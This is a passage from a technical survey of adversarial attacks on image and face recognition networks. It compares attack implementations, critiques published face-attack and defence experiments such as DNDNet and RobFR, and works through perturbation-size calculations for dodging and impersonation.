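Two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. On CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, but the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version scored about 26%. The toolbox starts APGD from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets.

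On ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2% in L2 and 39.1% in L∞, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9% and 97%. The original code used cross-entropy as its loss, and AdvLib used a loss based on differences between class scores.

Scores for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner also vary between software libraries. DeepFool's L2 optimality of 67% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network came from the Foolbox version, which succeeded on every image. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version used all 2,000 passes, succeeded on only 78.1% of images and scored 47.9%. Carlini-Wagner's L2 scores, averaged over the five CIFAR-10 networks, ranged from about 65% to 82% across five libraries. These gaps are larger than many of the differences between the leading attacks, so a comparison needs to name the software and its settings as well as the attack.

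In the AAAI 2025 version of the benchmark paper, Cinà and colleagues suggest testing new defences with attacks other than the ones researchers normally use. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the most consistent performers and advises researchers to check an attack's code before relying on its results.

### Combining attacks, and ranking networks

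Scionis and colleagues (2026) used a selection procedure to build a different combination of attacks for each of four norms: L1, L2, L∞ and L0, the number of changed values. The candidates did not include DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner or EAD, and no candidate appeared in all four final combinations. The L1 and L∞ combinations both used APGDmin, PDPGD and FMN but divided the computation among them differently.

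With 12,000 passes per image, the L1 combination matched or beat the standard AutoAttack set on all 13 networks held back for testing, and the L∞ combination did so on 10. These counts are based on whole curves of accuracy against perturbation budget. At the single L∞ budget that AutoAttack normally uses for each data set, the L∞ combination matched or beat AutoAttack on five of the 13 networks, although AutoAttack's average lead was 0.2 percentage points.

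The choice of norm also changes which network looks safest. One CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist L∞ attacks, still classified 66.7% of images correctly at an L∞ budget of 8/255, but only 7.8% at an L1 budget of 12. Another, trained to resist L1 attacks, classified 35.7% and 51.7% correctly at those budgets, respectively. Over the full range of budgets, the L∞-trained network ranked 1st of 20 in L∞ and 14th in L1, while the L1-trained network ranked 16th in L∞ and 1st in L1.

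## SmartBox and the face experiments around it

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at IIIT-Delhi and their colleagues ran FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the Elastic-Net attack (EAD) on face images. They published the SmartBox toolbox, two studies of the VGG-Face network and the DNDNet defence. They were mainly interested in defences and used the attacks mostly to test them.

### A toolbox for comparing defences

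*SmartBox* (Goel, Singh and Agarwal, 2018) is an open-source Python toolbox for testing defences of face recognition. Its attacks include DeepFool, gradient methods, Elastic-Net and the "L2 attack", the group's name for Carlini-Wagner. The toolbox also contains detectors for identifying altered images and mitigation methods, which are meant to get the right answer from them. Users can compare a new detector with older ones on the same altered faces.

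Shared software gives researchers the same version of each attack, but if that version is weak, every defence tested against it will look better than it is.

The altered faces came from the Extended Yale Face Database B, a set of laboratory portraits of fewer than 40 people lit from many directions. The set is useful for checking that an attack works and for comparing defences fairly, because little besides the lighting changes between pictures. The varied lighting is also a useful test, because the IIIT-Delhi group found in its 2018 study of VGG-Face that very bright or very dark photographs caused false alarms in its detector.

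Perturbation sizes measured on such a set would be a poor guide to the sizes needed against larger systems. A classifier with fewer than 40 names has far fewer boundaries around each face than one with thousands, so the nearest boundary is probably further away. DeepFool also runs much faster with so few names. Forty people form only 780 different pairs, far too few to measure false matches as rare as NIST's one-in-a-million threshold.

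### Universal perturbations and borrowed ones

*Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (Goswami, Ratha and colleagues, 2018) tested DeepFool and a related method, the universal perturbation, on faces. *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition* (Goswami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) added Carlini-Wagner and EAD.

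A universal perturbation is a single pattern v that fools a network on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues developed it from DeepFool in 2017. The calculation works roughly as follows:

1. Start with v = 0 and a collection of training images.
2. Add v to the next image. If the network still gives its original answer, compute a small extra step that takes the image across the boundary, and add that step to v.
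3. If v is now too large, shrink it back to the allowed size.
4. Keep going through the collection until v fools enough of the images.

Both studies attacked VGG-Face, a network trained on 2.6 million pictures of 2,622 people. In 2018, Goswami and colleagues used DeepFool and universal perturbations only on this network because it was the only one with pre-computed models from the attacks' inventors.

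The 2019 study computed its perturbations on ImageNet and then added them to faces. This suits a universal perturbation, which is meant to work on images outside its training set, although one trained on faces would probably do better. It is a strange way to use the other three attacks, which compute each perturbation for one image.

The linear example from the DeepFool section shows the problem. With slopes of (3, 4) and a score of 10, DeepFool's step was (−1.2, −1.6), which lowered the score by exactly 10. For a face with slopes of (4, −3), the same step changes the score by −4.8 + 4.8 = 0, so the attack has no effect. Real images have many thousands of pixel values, and their slopes may partly agree, but a borrowed perturbation need not point towards a face's nearest boundary.

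The gradients may have come from a different network too. ImageNet photographs show objects and animals, which have no correct label among VGG-Face's 2,622 people, so a VGG network trained to classify objects would have been a more natural choice for computing the perturbations. In that case, the perturbations also had to transfer from one network to another. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence of what an attacker with full access to VGG-Face could do.

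### A large effect on one database and none on the other

Goswami and colleagues tested face verification on two main sets of photographs. From PaSC, the Point and Shoot Challenge, they used 4,688 frontal images of 293 people, taken with ordinary digital cameras. From MEDS, the Multiple Encounters Dataset, which has higher image quality, they used 858 frontal images of 518 people. They reported the accept rate, which is the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts, at two thresholds. One threshold allows 1% false accepts, and at the other, false accepts and false rejects are equally common.

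| Database and threshold | Accept rate, original | Accept rate, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| PaSC, 1% false accepts | 54.3% | 28.6% |
| PaSC, equal errors | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| MEDS, 1% false accepts | 78.4% | 78.8% |
| MEDS, equal errors | 93.3% | 93.2% |

DeepFool's perturbations nearly halved the accept rate on PaSC at the stricter threshold but did not change it on MEDS. At the lenient threshold, where more than 15% of different-person pairs already pass, the accept rate on PaSC fell by only five percentage points. Goswami and colleagues show the accept rates for universal perturbations, Carlini-Wagner and EAD only as bars in a chart. They describe the same general pattern, with large losses on PaSC and smaller ones on MEDS.

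The loss on PaSC is surprisingly large. DeepFool's median L2 size on the ImageNet networks described earlier was about 0.3. Over a 224 by 224 colour image, this is a typical change of a fifth of one pixel level, which rounding would mostly erase. It is hard to see how such a small change, computed for a different image, could make a network reject half of the matches it used to accept. The perturbations may have been much larger than DeepFool's usual ones, or another step in preparing the altered images may have caused part of the loss. Goswami and colleagues used default settings and do not report the perturbation sizes, so readers cannot tell.

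### Grid lines, bit flips and a moving threshold

Goswami and colleagues also tried distortions that need no knowledge of the network. One draws four to ten thin black lines across the picture. Another flips high-order bits in randomly chosen pixels, changing 3% of pixels by 128 levels, 5% by 64 and 10% by 32. On PaSC, the lines lowered VGG-Face's accept rate to 3.2% and the bit flips to 1.3%.

In 2018, Goswami and colleagues concluded that simple image processing did as much damage as computed perturbations. But the two kinds of change differ greatly in size. The bit flips are plainly visible, and on a 224 by 224 colour image their L2 size is about 43, more than 100 times DeepFool's usual size on ImageNet.

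The accept rates also need careful interpretation because, for each distortion, Goswami and colleagues altered a random half of the images before recomputing the scores. About a quarter of the pairs therefore consisted of two unaltered photographs. At a fixed threshold, those pairs alone would have kept the accept rate at about a quarter of its original value.

That original value is uncertain, because the 2019 paper gives VGG-Face's accept rate on unaltered PaSC images as 31.2% in one table and 54.3% in others. Even a quarter of the lower figure is 7.8%, well above 3.2% and 1.3%. The threshold must therefore have risen to keep false accepts at 1%, probably because black lines and heavy noise make the network score pictures of different people as more similar.

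A deployed system would keep its old threshold, so grid lines would cause fewer false rejections and more false matches than the published figures suggest. If Goswami and colleagues scored DeepFool the same way, its 28.6% on PaSC also mixes dodging with impersonation. The figure would then measure how well the scores still separate same-person pairs from different-person pairs, not the attack's success rate.

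### Why low resolution helps the attacker

PaSC and MEDS differ in the cameras, the people and the lighting, so comparing them cannot show that image quality is responsible. Goswami and colleagues tested this more directly by shrinking the MEDS photographs by larger and larger factors before adding the perturbations. At each size, they divided the accept rate under attack by the accept rate without an attack, to exclude the harm done by shrinking alone. The ratio fell steadily as the resolution dropped.

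By the same measure, DeepFool's ratio at full resolution is about 1.0 on MEDS and 0.53 on PaSC. The shrinking test suggests that resolution explains some of this gap, but it doesn't show how much.

Smaller margins are one likely cause. The network gives two blurry photographs of a person a lower similarity score than two sharp ones, so the score starts closer to the threshold and a smaller perturbation can move it across. This follows from the dual-norm rule, in which the smallest successful perturbation is proportional to the margin. Another possible cause is that a small picture has little fine detail after the software enlarges it to fit the network, so an added fine pattern stands out more.

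If margins are the main cause, low resolution makes the system more vulnerable to any disturbance, including random noise, rather than making these attacks better. Adding random noise of the same size to the shrunken photographs would have helped test this, but the experiment had no such control.

### Detecting the perturbations from hidden layers

Goswami and colleagues' detector looks at the network's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the image and the embedding. They first ran 40,000 unaltered faces through the network and averaged the outputs of each layer. For a new image, the detector measures how far each layer's outputs a are from their averages μ:

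distance = Σ |aᵢ − μᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + |μᵢ|)

The Canberra distance divides the difference between each output and its average by the sum of their magnitudes, then adds the results. If a layer has two outputs with averages of 4 and 1, and a new image gives 6 and 3, both outputs have risen by 2, but the first adds 2/10 to the distance and the second adds 2/4. Small outputs therefore count for as much as large ones, which helps if a perturbation mainly disturbs units that normally have small outputs. VGG-Face has 20 such layers, so each image yields 20 distances. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, learns from examples which combinations of distances indicate an altered image.

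The detector worked very well on grid lines, bit flips and blocked-out parts of the face when its training examples included the same distortions. With VGG-Face, its accuracy was at least 99.7% on PaSC and between 84.4% and 86.8% on MEDS.

Attackers do not have to use a method that the defender has trained on. Goswami and colleagues therefore left out one kind of attack at a time during training and tested the detector on it:

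| Attack left out of training | Accuracy on MEDS | Accuracy on PaSC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| Universal perturbation | 53.4% | 63.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| EAD | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Grid lines, bit flips and blocked-out regions | 58.1% | 53.9% |

The detector was no better at spotting DeepFool on PaSC than guessing, which would give 50% accuracy. DeepFool had halved the accept rate on that dataset. The detector's accuracy on unseen EAD images was at most 63%, even after training on Carlini-Wagner, a very similar attack.

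Goswami and colleagues report that two older detectors did worse, with accuracies between 32% and 47%, and conclude that theirs generalises better. But a detector that is right less than half of the time still provides useful information, because a defender who knows this in advance can reverse its answers. In the test with DeepFool on PaSC, one of the older detectors was right on 34.1% of images. With its answers reversed, it would have been right on 65.9%, well above the new detector's 50.6%.

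Universal perturbations should be the easiest of the four computed attacks to detect, since they add the same pattern to every image. Agarwal and Ratha (2018) studied this in *Are image-agnostic universal adversarial perturbations for face recognition difficult to detect?* According to Goswami and colleagues, a simple classifier using compressed pixel data detected the pattern with high accuracy. Goswami and colleagues' own results for unseen attacks suggest that universal perturbations are no easier to detect than the others when the defender has no examples of the pattern.

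The *FaceGuard* paper (Deb, 2020), which proposes a later defence for face recognition, also describes existing defences as overfitting to the perturbations in their training sets and failing on unseen attacks. Attackers who know about the detector are even harder to detect. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten proposed detectors and defeated all of them by writing new loss functions, which can reward an image both for fooling the network and for passing the detector. Goswami and colleagues' perturbations were not designed to evade a detector, so even their best detection rates apply only to attackers who ignore it.

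The same group also tried to repair altered images. Their method, selective dropout, switches off the parts of the network that react most strongly to distortion and smooths the image with a filter. It raised VGG-Face's accept rate on distorted PaSC images from 14.6% to 24.8%, but for DeepFool's perturbations the rate rose only from 28.6% to 28.8%. The filter replaces each pixel with the median of a 5 by 5 block, which should remove very faint noise, so the small gain is another reason to wonder what the perturbations looked like.

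### FGSM on a face classifier

Goel, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *DNDNet*, used SmartBox's attacks to test a new defence. Unlike the 2019 study, theirs ran the attacks directly on the networks under test. For faces, they took 3,224 PaSC images of 293 people, put 80% of each person's pictures in the training set and asked the network to identify the people in the rest. They ran FGSM with ε = 0.1:

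| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 65.18% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 60.27% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.0% | 65.13% |

Without an attack or a defence, DenseNet-121 identified 64.98% of the faces and ResNet-50 about 60.1%. The test set has roughly 645 images, so an accuracy of 0.1% means at most one correct answer. Random guessing among 293 people would get about two right.

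This is a much stronger result than Ma's, where FGSM left an accuracy of 42.45% at ε = 0.03. One reason is the larger budget. Goel and colleagues do not state their pixel scale, but if it runs from 0 to 1, their ε is 25.5/255, more than three times the usual 8/255, and FGSM would have an L2 size of nearly 39 on a 224 by 224 colour image. The networks were also weaker. Goel and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 from scratch on the PaSC training set, which has about nine pictures per person, and both misidentified more than a third of the faces before any attack. The result shows that one gradient step can completely defeat a small face classifier when the budget is large, but not how a well-trained face network would perform under attack at 8/255.

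Carlini-Wagner also reduced accuracy to 0%, although Goel and colleagues do not say on which of their three data sets. They ran a long search, with nine values of c and 5,000 iterations. Because its perturbations can be any size, the attack should eventually fool any network whose gradients it can use, so the 0% mainly confirms that it ran properly. The size of the perturbations would have been the useful measurement. They report no accuracy on undefended networks for EAD or DeepFool.

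### A defence that hides the gradient

DNDNet, short for "Do not disturb Network", adds one layer in front of an ordinary network. The layer computes

L(I) = (I − a)^(1/k), as a approaches I

where I is the image, a is a constant and k is a number greater than 1. Goel and colleagues used k = 3, the cube root. The network then receives I + L(I) instead of I. Since a approaches I, the difference approaches zero, and so does its cube root. The network receives the original image.

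The slope behaves very differently. The cube root of a difference d has a slope of 1/(3d^(2/3)), which grows without limit as d shrinks:

| Difference d | Cube root | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 3,333 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite |

An attack that computes gradients through this layer gets an undefined result. In the experiments, FGSM returned images with no perturbation, while Carlini-Wagner and EAD returned black images, which the defender could discard. The high accuracies in the "with defence" column were therefore measured on images that the attack had failed to alter.

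Goel and colleagues show that the layer leaves the network's output unchanged, and they present this as an advantage because accuracy does not suffer. But the layer also doesn't make the network harder to fool, since any perturbation that works without it works with it. The smallest successful perturbation is the same size with or without the layer, whichever norm is used to measure it.

An attacker who knows about the layer can delete it from a private copy of the network, run FGSM or DeepFool on that copy, and send the result to the defended version. Goel and colleagues leave such attackers to future work and claim protection only when the attacker has limited knowledge or none. Even that claim is doubtful, because the layer would not change perturbations computed on a surrogate network.

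Their own test with PGD gives further reason for doubt. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the accuracy of an undefended VGG-16 to 0%, while the defended one kept 51.4%, about 26 percentage points less than in the FGSM test. Goel and colleagues attribute the drop to the random noise with which PGD starts. If they are right, random noise alone made the defended network misclassify about a quarter of the test images, which suggests that it is not robust.

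The defensive distillation that Carlini and Wagner broke also hid gradients from attackers. In *Plug-And-Pipeline*, B.S., Revanur and colleagues write that networks trained only on one-step attacks "merely appear to be robust" because their gradients are masked. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built *RobustBench*, a standard benchmark, partly because faulty tests so often overestimate robustness.

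### The missing perturbation sizes

These face experiments differ too much in method to rank the three families of attack. The VGG-Face studies and DNDNet also leave out most of the sizes that a ranking would need:

| Attack | Effect on faces | Size of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Identification on PaSC falls to 0.0–0.1% | ε = 0.1, pixel scale not stated |
| DeepFool | Accept rate nearly halves on PaSC, no change on MEDS | Not reported |
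| Carlini-Wagner | Accept rate falls on PaSC, less on MEDS | Not reported |
| EAD | Accept rate falls on PaSC, less on MEDS | Not reported |

The FGSM result is the clearest, because the attack used the target network's own gradients and had a stated limit on perturbation size. It is not comparable with DeepFool's 28.6%, which comes from verification instead of identification, a different target network, and perturbations computed on another network. DeepFool may well have done less damage simply because its perturbations were far smaller.

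The experiments show that Carlini-Wagner and EAD perturbations computed on other images can still disturb a face network, at least on poor photographs. They do not show which attack needs the smaller change, or whether EAD's advantage in L1 and Carlini-Wagner's in L2 carry over from ImageNet to faces. To find out, researchers would have to compute both attacks on the face images, using the face network's gradients, and report the perturbation sizes in all three norms.

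## Attacks on face verification, where there are no classes

Attacks on verification need an objective built from the similarity score instead of class scores. Let s(x) be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of photograph x and a fixed reference photograph, and let

f(x) = s(x) − τ

The system accepts the pair when f is zero or more. An attacker has to make f negative to dodge recognition, or raise a negative f to zero to impersonate the person in the reference photograph.

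### The attacks rewritten

With this f, each attack keeps its usual form. These are the versions for dodging:

| Attack | Calculation |
|---|---|
| FGSM | δ = −ε · sign(∇f) |
| BIM, PGD | The same in small steps, with a new gradient each time |
| DeepFool | Add −f · ∇f / ‖∇f‖², and repeat until f is negative |
| Carlini-Wagner | Minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(f(x + δ), −κ) |
| EAD | Minimise c · max(f(x + δ), −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² |

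For impersonation, the attacker replaces f with −f throughout.

Yang and colleagues wrote the Carlini-Wagner attack this way for their RobFR benchmark, with κ = 0 and squared distance instead of similarity. *Face-Off* (2020) adapts PGD and Carlini-Wagner to the distance between embeddings and includes a margin κ. In the similarity version, κ = 0.05 makes the attack continue until the score is 0.05 below the threshold. EAD needs no other change, because its shrinkage step depends only on the pixel values.

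DeepFool becomes simpler, because with a single boundary it needs only one gradient per iteration.

Like BIM, these attacks cannot start from an unaltered copy of the reference photograph, because the gradient there is zero. Adding a small random change to the copy first makes the gradient nonzero.

### One DeepFool step on a face

Suppose two photographs of a person have a similarity of 0.70, the threshold is 0.30 and the gradient of the similarity has an L2 norm of 0.4. The margin f is 0.40, so DeepFool's first step has length

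|f| / ‖∇f‖ = 0.40 / 0.4 = 1.0

An L2 size of 1.0, spread over all the values of a 112 by 112 crop, is a typical change of 1.0/194, or 0.0052, per value. This is about 1.3 grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

Using FaceNet's squared distance instead of similarity gives the same step, because it doubles both the margin and the gradient norm. The similarities of 0.70 and 0.30 become distances of 0.60 and 1.40, so the margin is 0.80, and the gradient norm is also 0.8.

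The step assumes that the similarity falls linearly, but cosine similarity is not linear. If a is the embedding of the attacked photograph and s is the similarity, the gradient of s with respect to a has length √(1 − s²) / ‖a‖. For a given ‖a‖, this length is zero at s = 1, 71% of its maximum at s = 0.70 and at its maximum at s = 0. The similarity of a matching pair therefore falls slowly at first and then faster.

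A similarity of 0.70 is an angle of 45.6 degrees between the embeddings, and the threshold of 0.30 is an angle of 72.5 degrees. If the embedding turned at a steady rate as the perturbation grew, the gradient norm of 0.4 would mean a turn of 32 degrees per unit of L2, and the photograph would reach the threshold at an L2 size of 0.84. DeepFool's first step of 1.0 would go 19% too far, and the attack would stop there because the system would already reject the pair. An attacker could avoid overshooting by writing f in terms of the angle, or by searching back along the step for the threshold.

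PGD does not stop at the threshold and can go far past it. *AdvBiom* (2023) shows a photograph that PGD altered until its similarity to the original was 0.12 on an ArcFace network, though any score below the threshold of 0.36 would have prevented a match.

DeepFool's step length only estimates the smallest perturbation. A guaranteed lower limit requires the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest gradient norm anywhere near the photograph. If the norm never exceeded 0.5 in that region, no perturbation of L2 size below 0.40/0.5 = 0.8 could succeed. Zhang and Sun (2025) point out in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* that computing this constant exactly is intractable even for a two-layer network, and that approximating it often takes minutes per image.

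### How the threshold affects dodging and impersonation

Raising the threshold brings it closer to the scores of matching pairs and further from the scores of different-person pairs. In the next table, only the threshold changes, and the turning rate stays at 32 degrees per unit of L2. The matching pair starts at a similarity of 0.70 and the different-person pair at 0.

| Threshold | Where it comes from | L2 size to dodge | L2 size to impersonate |
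|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | Mahmoudifar's system | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 0.27 | ArcFace, 1% false accepts | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 0.32 | ArcFace, 0.1% false accepts | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 0.42 | FaceNet in RobFR | 0.61 | 0.77 |

*Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (2023) gives the two ArcFace thresholds as 27.25% and 31.99%, presumably cosine similarities. In this example, allowing a tenth as many false accepts reduces the perturbation needed for dodging by about 10% and increases the perturbation needed for impersonation by 19%. The network is equally sensitive to pixel changes in every row, so a comparison of networks that reports only dodging, or only impersonation, partly measures where each network's threshold is set.

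### Attacking the classifier or the embedding

An attacker could also use the class scores to fool the network as a classifier and hope that verification fails too. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, compared this approach with a direct attack on the embedding of the VGG-Face network. The direct attack, LOTS, follows the gradient of the squared distance between the photograph's embedding and a target embedding. It scales each step so that the largest change to any pixel is one grey level, and stops when the distance falls below a threshold that gives a false accept rate of 0.1%.

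Rozsa and colleagues used 12 photographs and tried to make each one match every other person among the network's 2,622. Against the classifier, LOTS failed to produce a match for 41 to 45 of the target people per photograph within its limit of 500 steps. They concluded that systems comparing embeddings were easier to attack than the classifier. Aiming at a target embedding also generally fooled the classifier with less visible changes than aiming at its class probabilities.

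In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) tested whether attacks on a classifier carry over to verification. They added a scoring layer for 500 people to a ResNet-50-type network trained on VGGFace2. They then ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on the class scores, with five values of c and up to 1,000 iterations.

Their second attack, on "deep features", does not use the scoring layer. It minimises the distance between the embeddings of the attacked photograph and a guide photograph of someone else, while changing each pixel value by at most 5, 7 or 10 grey levels. The targeted version stops when the nearest of 500 average embeddings belongs to the chosen person, and the untargeted version stops when the nearest no longer belongs to the person in the attacked photograph. These attacks succeeded on 95.6% to 96.8% of images.

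Massoli and colleagues then used the altered images for verification, at a threshold of 0.448. The table shows how often the system made the error the attacker wanted, before and after the attack:

| Attack | Impersonation | Dodging |
|---|---|---|
| Deep features, targeted, limit 5 | 4.0% → 92.8% | 5.4% → 18.9% |
| Deep features, targeted, limit 10 | 4.4% → 93.6% | 4.3% → 26.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 50.5% → 34.9% | 4.0% → 17.1% |
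| Deep features, untargeted, limit 5 | 19.9% → 81.5% | 4.1% → 9.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 8.0% → 9.3% | 4.0% → 6.2% |

The deep-feature attack was far better at impersonation. One reason is that a classifier's last layer can give great weight to a few numbers in the embedding. Suppose person A's score exceeds person B's by e₁ − 8e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the first two numbers of the embedding. The attacked photograph of A has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6), another photograph of A has (0.6, 0, 0.8) and one of B has (0, 1, 0). Raising e₂ from 0 to just over 0.1 makes the classifier label the attacked photograph as B. But its similarity to A's other photograph only falls from 0.96 to about 0.955, and its similarity to B's only rises from 0 to about 0.1. A verification system would still accept the two photographs of A as a match and reject the match with B.

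Measurements by Massoli and colleagues fit this explanation. Embeddings of images from the classifier attacks were further from the target person's average embedding than those from the deep-feature attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack is also designed to keep the perturbation as small as possible, so its objective doesn't reward moving the embedding beyond the classifier's boundary unless the attacker sets a large κ.

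However, the targeted Carlini-Wagner result for impersonation is hard to interpret. The system accepted 50.5% of those pairs before any attack, compared with about 4% for the deep-feature attack. Both sets supposedly contained random pairs of different people, so something else must have differed. The journal version, Massoli, Carrara and Amato (2021), has the same figure and calls the attack's behaviour "unpredictable". The untargeted attacks started from more similar acceptance rates and still show a very large difference.

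For dodging, the targeted deep-feature attack loses nearly all its advantage over Carlini-Wagner. With a limit of 5, it added 13.5 percentage points to the error rate, and Carlini-Wagner added 13.1. If both verification tests used the same images, at least 74% of the deep-feature images matched both the target and their own person. This is possible because an embedding halfway between two others at right angles has a similarity of 0.71 to both. Neither attack used the verification score as its objective, so an attacker who lowers f directly could dodge much more easily than these results suggest.

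### Carlini-Wagner and EAD on the same face network

A later experiment, in Massoli, Falchi and Amato's *Cross-Resolution Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2020), included EAD. They again attacked the class scores, then used each altered photograph to search a gallery of 8,631 average embeddings. This is identification by search rather than verification, but it also depends on embeddings. They report a "hit rate" that is higher when the attacker does better, so it presumably counts searches that return the attacker's chosen person first.

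These results are for full-resolution photographs and a normally trained network. Both attacks tried ten values of c:

| Attack | Iterations per value of c | Success against classifier | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 10 | 32.7% | 3.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100 | 100% | 2.3% |
| EAD, β = 0.1 | 10 | 87.0% | 25.1% |
| EAD, β = 0.1 | 100 | 100% | 6.2% |
| EAD, β = 1 | 10 | 27.9% | 25.5% |
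| EAD, β = 1 | 100 | 91.0% | 16.8% |

EAD had the higher hit rate here and in every other matched setting, across four resolutions and two networks. Longer searches made both attacks more successful against the classifier but lowered their hit rates, probably because a longer search finds a smaller perturbation, which moves the embedding less. EAD may therefore have the higher hit rate simply because its perturbations were larger, but the results tables do not include the perturbation sizes needed to check this. Massoli and colleagues again found an attack aimed at embeddings much more effective than either of these.

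### Fifteen networks in one benchmark

RobFR, the broadest test of its time, attacks the verification score directly. Yang and colleagues ran FGSM, BIM, the momentum method (MIM) and Carlini-Wagner against 15 ordinary face networks and nine defences. They measured dodging and impersonation in both L2 and L∞, but used Carlini-Wagner only in L2. The main results come from the standard 6,000 pairs of Labeled Faces in the Wild, half of them matching.

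BIM and MIM took 20 steps per run, and Carlini-Wagner took 100. Yang and colleagues plot success rate against budget and report the median smallest perturbation for each attack. The sizes below are these medians in grey levels, with L2 given per pixel value.

Carlini-Wagner found the smallest L2 perturbations on all 15 networks, but its lead over BIM was only 2% to 9%. FGSM's L2 perturbations were 12% to 78% larger than BIM's. Adding momentum made BIM slightly worse, which is consistent with momentum's small effect on networks that the attacker can inspect.

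BIM's median L∞ perturbation for dodging was between 1.06 and 1.78 grey levels. The usual budget of 8/255 (8 grey levels) is at least four times as large, so most white-box attacks on these networks should succeed within it. Success rates measured at that budget would hide most of the differences between the networks.

Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as harder than dodging. Their white-box measurements show the opposite on 14 of the 15 networks. The Carlini-Wagner medians for seven of them, ordered by threshold, are:

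| Network | Threshold, as a cosine | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-IR | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| FaceNet | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| SphereFace | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ArcFace | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| CosFace | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| MobileFace | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| MobileNet | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

FaceNet is the only network on which impersonation needs a larger perturbation than dodging, and it has the second-highest threshold. On networks with low thresholds, impersonation needs a perturbation about 20% to 40% smaller than dodging does. AM-IR is a clear exception, probably because its scores for different people are also higher. The perturbation needed depends on the distance between the threshold and the scores on each side.

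### Training losses and architectures

Yang and colleagues conclude that a network's architecture affects its robustness more than the loss used to train it, and that larger networks usually resist attack better. The Carlini-Wagner medians for dodging support this. They range from 0.59 to 0.85 across seven architectures trained with the same loss, but only from 0.70 to 0.85 across five losses used on the same architecture. For impersonation, the loss matters at least as much as the architecture, with medians from 0.49 to 0.71 across the losses and from 0.39 to 0.55 across the architectures.

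Part of this comes from the thresholds. Adding a network's two medians largely removes their effect, because moving the threshold makes one kind of attack easier and the other harder. The sums range from 1.01 to 1.40 across architectures and from 1.23 to 1.49 across losses. Architecture therefore does seem to matter more, at least among these networks. The network trained with plain softmax, an ordinary classification loss, has the highest sum, even though ArcFace and CosFace were designed to separate people more widely.

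*Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (2021) also found that a deeper, more accurate network of about 100 layers needed larger perturbations than a 50-layer ArcFace network. That test used a black-box attack, so the perturbation sizes also depend on how many queries the attacker may make. In RobFR, accuracy alone is a poor guide to robustness. Plain softmax and SphereFace-IR are both 99.6% accurate, but their sums are 1.49 and 1.33.

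### Nine defences

The RobFR defences include three that change the input and six kinds of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. The table gives median sizes for dodging:

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | FGSM, L2 | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | BIM, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (range of 15 networks) | 98.2–99.7% | 0.73–1.53 | 0.54–0.85 | 1.06–1.78 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.46 | 0.75 | 2.77 |
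| Fewer levels per pixel value | 99.6% | 1.37 | 0.78 | 2.00 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.50 | 1.86 | 4.56 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 91.3% | 4.14 | 2.06 | 10.34 |
| TRADES, a variant of it | 91.0% | 4.37 | 2.38 | 10.59 |

Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the attack used to test it. Against FGSM, JPEG compression is better than having no defence on any of the 15 networks, but it gives no clear protection against Carlini-Wagner, because its median of 0.75 is within the undefended range.

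Random resizing and padding seems to be a stronger defence, but its randomness means the attacker gets a slightly different gradient each time. An attacker who averaged the gradient over many random versions of the image would probably need a smaller perturbation.

Adversarial training gives the best protection in L∞. Fooling the network trained with PGD takes perturbations about six to ten times as large as fooling the undefended networks. It was trained on L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, and in L2 the perturbations need to be only about two to four times as large. It also gets nearly 9% of pairs wrong without any attack. The other four versions, which combine adversarial training with losses designed for faces, are less accurate, at 85.0% to 88.9%, and their Carlini-Wagner medians for dodging are no higher than 2.00.

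### The Turku thesis: FGSM and PGD by budget

Mahmoudifar attacked his FaceNet-type network at five small budgets, given here in grey levels. He used 200 matching and 200 non-matching pairs. The system's decisions on these pairs were all correct beforehand, so the success rates below are also the false-reject and false-accept rates under attack.

| L∞ budget | FGSM, dodging | PGD, dodging | FGSM, impersonation | PGD, impersonation |
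|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 6.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.51 | 14.5% | 16.5% | 29.0% | 32.5% |
| 0.77 | 22.5% | 27.5% | 43.5% | 55.5% |
| 1.02 | 31.5% | 39.0% | 62.5% | 72.0% |
| 1.28 | 39.5% | 49.5% | 72.0% | 82.5% |

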